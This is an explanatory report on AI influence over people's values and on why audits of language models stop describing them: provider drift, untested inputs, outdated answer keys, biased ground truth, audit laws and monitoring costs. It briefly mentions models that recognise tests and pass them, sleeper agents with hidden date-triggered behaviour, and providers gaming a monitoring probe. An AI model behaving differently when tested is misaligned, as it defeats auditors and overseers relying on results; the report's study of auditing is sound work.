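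Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule. A system may influence a person only if every version of that person who could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. This rule permits teaching that nobody would regret, but it permits no influence in Bob's case because his two possible selves disagree. The researchers conclude that each of the eight objectives they compared either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain hopeful because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

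Their examples are small and use invented numbers, so they can prove that an objective can fail but not show how often it would. They also acknowledge that their framework cannot directly represent wishes about one's own future wishes. Alice's first request is such a wish, so some of the difficulty in her case may come from recording only what people choose. A developer could ask users which of their later requests they want the assistant to refuse, and for how long. That would not help with Bob, who was never asked whether he wanted to become a believer and would now approve of having become one.

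### Fixing the values of the present

The dispute is also about societies. A language model trained on text from a time when most people accepted slavery would have repeated that opinion to its users, and might have delayed the change in opinion. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project with the same lead author as the lock-in study, argues that present-day training data probably contains moral errors that we can't yet see. It proposes *progress alignment*, in which a system learns how values have changed over history and helps that change to continue.

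To test methods for learning values that change, researchers collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's texts. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of nine centuries. In the tests, a method must follow values as they change, predict later ones, or interact with simulated people whose values it also influences. One method retrains on each century's judgements in turn, and another projects past changes into the future.

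On the prediction test, the projection method scored 29.5 with RLHF, compared with 23.3 for the best version of simple retraining. With DPO, simple retraining scored slightly higher, at 31.7 compared with 30.1. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

The historical models have a more basic weakness, because they break the availability rule. The researchers started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so even their thirteenth-century model contains information about later moral views. A method that appears to predict a later century's values may be finding traces of them in the earlier model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and that the texts come from too few cultures.

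The scoring also depends on what counts as progress. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral change, but on the tests of prediction and influence, closeness to the values of later centuries scores higher. If a society became steadily less tolerant, a system that sped up the change would score well. Qiu and colleagues also mention having AI systems assist with moral philosophy. That could produce reasons for preferring one century's values to another's, which knowing the dates does not provide, but people would still have to judge whether the reasons were good.

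## When an audit stops describing the system

In an audit, someone other than a system's maker tests it against a standard, such as equal treatment of job applicants. Other people then rely on the result for months or years. The step from "it passed" to "it will behave acceptably" depends on four premises:

1. The system in use is the one the auditor tested.
2. It meets inputs similar to those in the test.
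3. The answers or outcomes that the auditor counted as correct are correct, and remain so.
4. The system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Stationarity would secure only some of these. Even if the world stood still, a provider could replace the model.

More tests of the same kind cannot establish the last premise, because a system that recognises a test can pass all of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions "sleeper agents", models in which researchers plant hidden behaviour, which might appear only after a certain date. These models show that the premise can fail, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

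### The same audit, a year apart

Many organisations use a language model run by an outside provider. They request the model by name, and the provider decides which model handles the request. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit three times over 13 months to see whether its results would last.

Each model played a venture capitalist who received a start-up's pitch with the founder's name and university, and decided whether to invest and how many euros. Varying the founder's gender, origin and university gave 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, so one pitch took 5,400 requests per model.

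| Round | Models | Pitches | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The main measure, calculated over all 248,400 requests, was the education premium, which is the extra money for founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua compared with founders from three less prestigious universities. Facchini uses this premium only to find out how long a measured result stays true, and doesn't claim that the premium is unfair.

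By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired their models from the first round, and the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. It received the same prompts as a year earlier, but its education premium had fallen from 16,950 to 12,966 euros, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts. Its premium of 0.30 standard deviations for founders with French names had disappeared.

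Facchini measured nine effects of this kind, and a joint test shows that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005). The evidence that the education premium itself fell is weaker. The fall is significant if every request counts as a separate observation, but the requests used only 36 founder names. It is no longer significant when the test accounts for the repeated names, so it might not appear with other names.

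In October, five weeks after the second round, GPT-4.1's premium was 0.38. That stability suggests the change over the year was more than ordinary variation between runs. Other models were less stable. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, a larger change than GPT-4.1's over a whole year. Facchini repeated the measurement only once for each model and cannot tell whether Claude's rise was lasting or just noise.

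### Version drift and product drift

Data goes stale when the world changes. Facchini describes two other forms of drift, which happen at the provider. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for instance through new safety filters, default settings or hardware. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. An example of version drift is the return of Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter, according to Anthropic's documents. An example of product drift came on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to its own documents.

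Facchini interprets GPT-4.1's change as version drift but concedes that the outputs cannot rule out a silent replacement. There is also some doubt about whether GPT-4.1 served the September 2025 requests, because Facchini did not log which model served each one and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that month. The identification relies on the code that sent the requests.

Facchini also worked out the present form of the theory after collecting the first two rounds, which supply much of the evidence for it, so those rounds do not test it independently. Before the October round, Facchini wrote down the expected direction of the premium, but in a private document rather than a public register.

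Organisations may have little time to repeat an audit when a provider retires a model. Facchini compared the notice companies promise for their standard models with the notice they gave.

| Company | Promised notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service |
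| Together AI, DeepSeek's host | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is on record |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not say whether either reason applied. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and none of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. Facchini was the only person who classified the documents, with help from a language model, so nobody has measured how much a second reader would agree.

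### The bias outlasted the models

The newer models also favoured founders from elite universities. This premium was positive in all 16 runs on the standard pitch, across ten models from five providers. In October, it was significantly positive in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium was much less predictable than its direction.

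| Provider | Model in 2025 | Premium | Successor | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 (0.37) | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 (0.42) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | €31,421 (0.24) | V4 Pro | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | Large 2411 | €24,084 (0.23) | Large 2512 | €19,691 (0.51) |

The figures in brackets are in standard deviations. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's amounts varied much less overall. An auditor therefore has to choose a scale in advance to say whether the bias grew or shrank.

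Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day, in September 2026. The other successors were audited a year after the models they replaced, so those comparisons may also reflect other changes at the provider. Only DeepSeek's change in the education premium remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The bias also took a different form in DeepSeek's new model. Among founders who received money, the gap between those from elite universities and those from other universities shrank from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. But the gap in the share of founders who received anything grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit of only the amounts paid to funded founders would have shown an improvement.

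Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to the whole class of models and recommends auditing the class instead of one model. Such an audit can show whether a bias exists, but applying a rule with a numerical limit also requires knowing the bias's size. The persistence of this premium is also weak evidence about other biases, because Facchini chose it for being large and common to all the models. GPT-4.1's premium for French names, for example, did not last the year.

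### How common silent changes are

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of task and found large differences, some for the worse. However, OpenAI had publicly labelled these as different versions, so the study does not show that a model changed while its name stayed the same.

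*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a sharper reversal in a model whose name stayed the same. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in long conversations, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different people ran the August and October tests, which could account for some of the change. But the results for GPT-4o were about the same on both dates, so a general difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal.

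*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by one company, by sending the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a sudden, lasting shift suggests that the system has changed.

Tracking over more than four months in 2025 found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so public weights do not guarantee that a company hosting them keeps its service the same. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes, but this does not rule out a change to GPT-4.1 after the tracking ended.

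No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot show whether a change matters to an audit. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the system splits text.

### Inputs the auditor never tried

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 cases at random from a system's current use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. When p is 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

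A year later, 10% of use consists of a kind of request that was absent from the test. The tests contain no information about it, so the system could fail every time. The bound on the overall failure rate is now

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10%

This is a hundred times the old bound, although the system has not changed. Someone who knows how the system works may have good reason to think the true rate is far lower, but the 3,000 tests are not evidence for that.

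Another 27,000 tests of the old kind would lower the first term to 0.009% but leave the total at about 10%. If the auditor instead tests 300 requests of the new kind and finds no failures, the bound for that kind falls to about 1% and the overall bound to about 0.2%. Confidence in the overall bound is slightly lower because two bounds must now both hold.

The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 cases are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 requests and made 100 variants of each, the variants of a given request may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 30 independent cases, and the bound is about 10% from the start.

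The six pitches in Facchini's October round differed only in the product and a closing phrase, but these small differences had a large effect on the premium. For each model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium disappeared for a company that made energy sensors for buildings. Part of this variation may be due to time, because every model received the pitches in the same order.

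If the auditor tested the types of requests that people now make, the old results may still be usable. The auditor can reweight them to match the new mix of requests, as in importance weighting, if the report gives results for each type. This also requires the operator to record what people now ask for, which the system may have influenced by changing their preferences.

### Answer keys that have aged

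An audit of factual accuracy compares a system's answers with an answer key. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a mark. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five widely used benchmarks for such errors. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change, and a search program looked up the current answers in July 2025. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

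| Benchmark | Released | Questions whose answers can change | Share of these with an outdated answer | Outdated share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

Some of these answers may not be outdated. A manual check found that about 10% of the retrieved answers were inaccurate, and each of those could make a valid answer look outdated. The 64% rate for BoolQ is particularly doubtful, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and even random answers would disagree with the key only half the time. A rate that high suggests a fault in the comparison as well as real ageing.

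A small share of outdated answers can reverse a close ranking. If 5% of an answer key is outdated, a system that gives the current answer to every question scores 95%, while one that gives the answers from the year of release scores 100%. Outdated documents in a test have a similar effect. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues found that these passages made models more likely to give outdated answers.

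One remedy is to record the date on which each answer was correct. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does this for questions from real use and finds that 46% have answers that can change. That is more than twice the highest share in the table, so the older benchmarks may understate the problem for systems that answer everyday questions. Stating the date changed the scores of some models but not others.

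### When past decisions serve as the truth

Fairness audits often treat past decisions as the correct answers, but those decisions may have been unfair from the start. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a model trained on such data can inherit both its bias and "a false claim of fairness".

In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group are qualified. Its managers hire 45 of the qualified applicants from group A, 25 from group B, and no unqualified applicants. A model learns to reproduce these decisions exactly.

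| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors, judged by the managers' decisions | 0% | 0% |
| Qualified applicants the model rejects | 10% | 50% |
| Applicants the model selects | 45% | 25% |

If an auditor treats the hiring managers' decisions as correct, the model will appear perfect, with equal error rates across groups. The data does not show whether rejected applicants were qualified, because it records no outcomes for them. Newer records will not help if the managers still decide the same way.

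The auditor can avoid using the answer key by comparing only how often the model selects people from each group. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* describes this method, which the city's audits of hiring software use. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get an *impact ratio*. For group B it is 25/45, or 0.56, so the audit would reveal the difference. The ratio alone cannot show whether the difference is justified. It would also be 0.56 if the managers had hired every qualified applicant and a smaller share of group B had been qualified.

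### Expiry dates and new audits

The simplest way to limit reliance on old results is to make them expire. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to DCWP (2023), the city department that enforces the law. The law was still in force in November 2026, when Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) listed the city's rules among current protections.

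A yearly audit has a predictable cost, but its timing is unrelated to when the system changes. If every endpoint changed at random times, at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues found, only about 42% would go a year without a change. A provider could replace a model the day after its audit, and the employer might not find out until the next audit.

The New York rule is also weaker in practice than it sounds. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance does not require employers to act on a bad audit result. Employers may still face legal claims over that result, because state law has expressly recognised unintentional discrimination since December 2025. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement.

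Facchini proposes repeating the audit whenever the model changes. Organisations would avoid auditing unchanged models unnecessarily, but they would have to be ready for an audit at short notice. The proposal also depends on somebody announcing the change. Facchini found dates for the replacements and retirements, but no dated notice that could explain the changes in GPT-4.1 or Claude Fable 5.1, so this rule alone would not have led to a new audit of either model.

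### Continuous monitoring

With continuous monitoring, nobody has to wait for a change to be announced. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a system classed as high-risk to monitor it throughout its lifetime. As Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for changes to another company's language model that the system is built on.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The tracker Digital Policy Alert nevertheless lists monitoring as applicable since 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. In the United States, National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before anyone had enforced it. The original version would have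 required risk assessments of hiring systems.

The cost of monitoring depends on what it measures. At GPT-4.1's prices, Chauvin and colleagues calculate that their hourly one-letter test costs $0.14 a year, while an hourly test with 100 algebra questions costs $332. The one-letter test was also slightly better at detecting small changes they had deliberately made to models. But it works only where the provider returns token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so. A provider could also recognise the test and keep its answers to it constant.

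Such a test can show that a system has changed but not whether it has become less fair or less accurate. It also can't detect a change in the inputs if the system stays the same. To catch both problems, an operator has to keep checking samples of real use, which takes staff time and, for outcomes such as loan defaults, a long wait.

### Version records and held weights

A version record stores, with every answer, the name of the model that produced it. This takes almost no effort once the provider supplies the name, and it would have removed the doubt about Facchini's first round. But it can miss changes, because the model's name does not cover filters, settings or hardware. In the later rounds, Facchini logged the name that the provider returned, and for Claude Fable 5.1 it was the same in September and October, although the measured premium had risen.

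The record should also include the auditor's own materials. Facchini had kept the exact prompts from 2025 and could show that they matched those from 2026, so a change in the test could not explain GPT-4.1's different results.

An organisation has the most control if it downloads a model's weights and runs them itself, because no provider can then replace the model or change its filters. But it has to pay for hardware and staff, and it can choose only among models whose developers release the weights. It also has to keep its software and hardware the same, because both can affect the output. A frozen model's knowledge also goes out of date, so the organisation will eventually want to replace the model and will then need a new audit.

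### False alarms

Anyone who checks a system repeatedly will eventually see an apparent change by chance. If an unchanged system has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm each week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, the operator can divide 5% by 52 and sound an alarm only for results that would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. This slows detection. Suppose a lasting change is three times as large as the usual random error in a weekly measurement. The original threshold would have an 85% chance of catching it in the first week. With the stricter threshold, that chance falls to 38%, and the chance of having caught the change reaches 85% only after four weeks.

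The same problem arises when one audit measures several things. With nine independent effects and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 37%. Facchini used the *Holm correction*, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. The fall in GPT-4.1's education premium had the third-smallest p-value, 0.084 in the test that allows for the 36 names, and multiplying it by seven gave about 0.59.

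An operator also needs to know how much an unchanged system's answers vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version the same questions twice, 2.8% of the answers differed in one case and 7.0% in another. If 5% of answers differ between March and June, that alone may not be evidence that the system changed.

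*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists false alarms, missed changes and cost as three things to keep low. Chauvin and colleagues prioritized avoiding false alarms. Their tracking covered about 375,000 endpoint-hours, so an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and large in absolute terms. They probably missed smaller changes as a result.

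A less strict threshold is reasonable if an alarm only leads to a full audit with fresh data to determine whether anything has changed. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would cause between two and three unnecessary audits a year. That is affordable if the audit is a set of automatic requests like Facchini's, but probably not if an outside firm must do each one.
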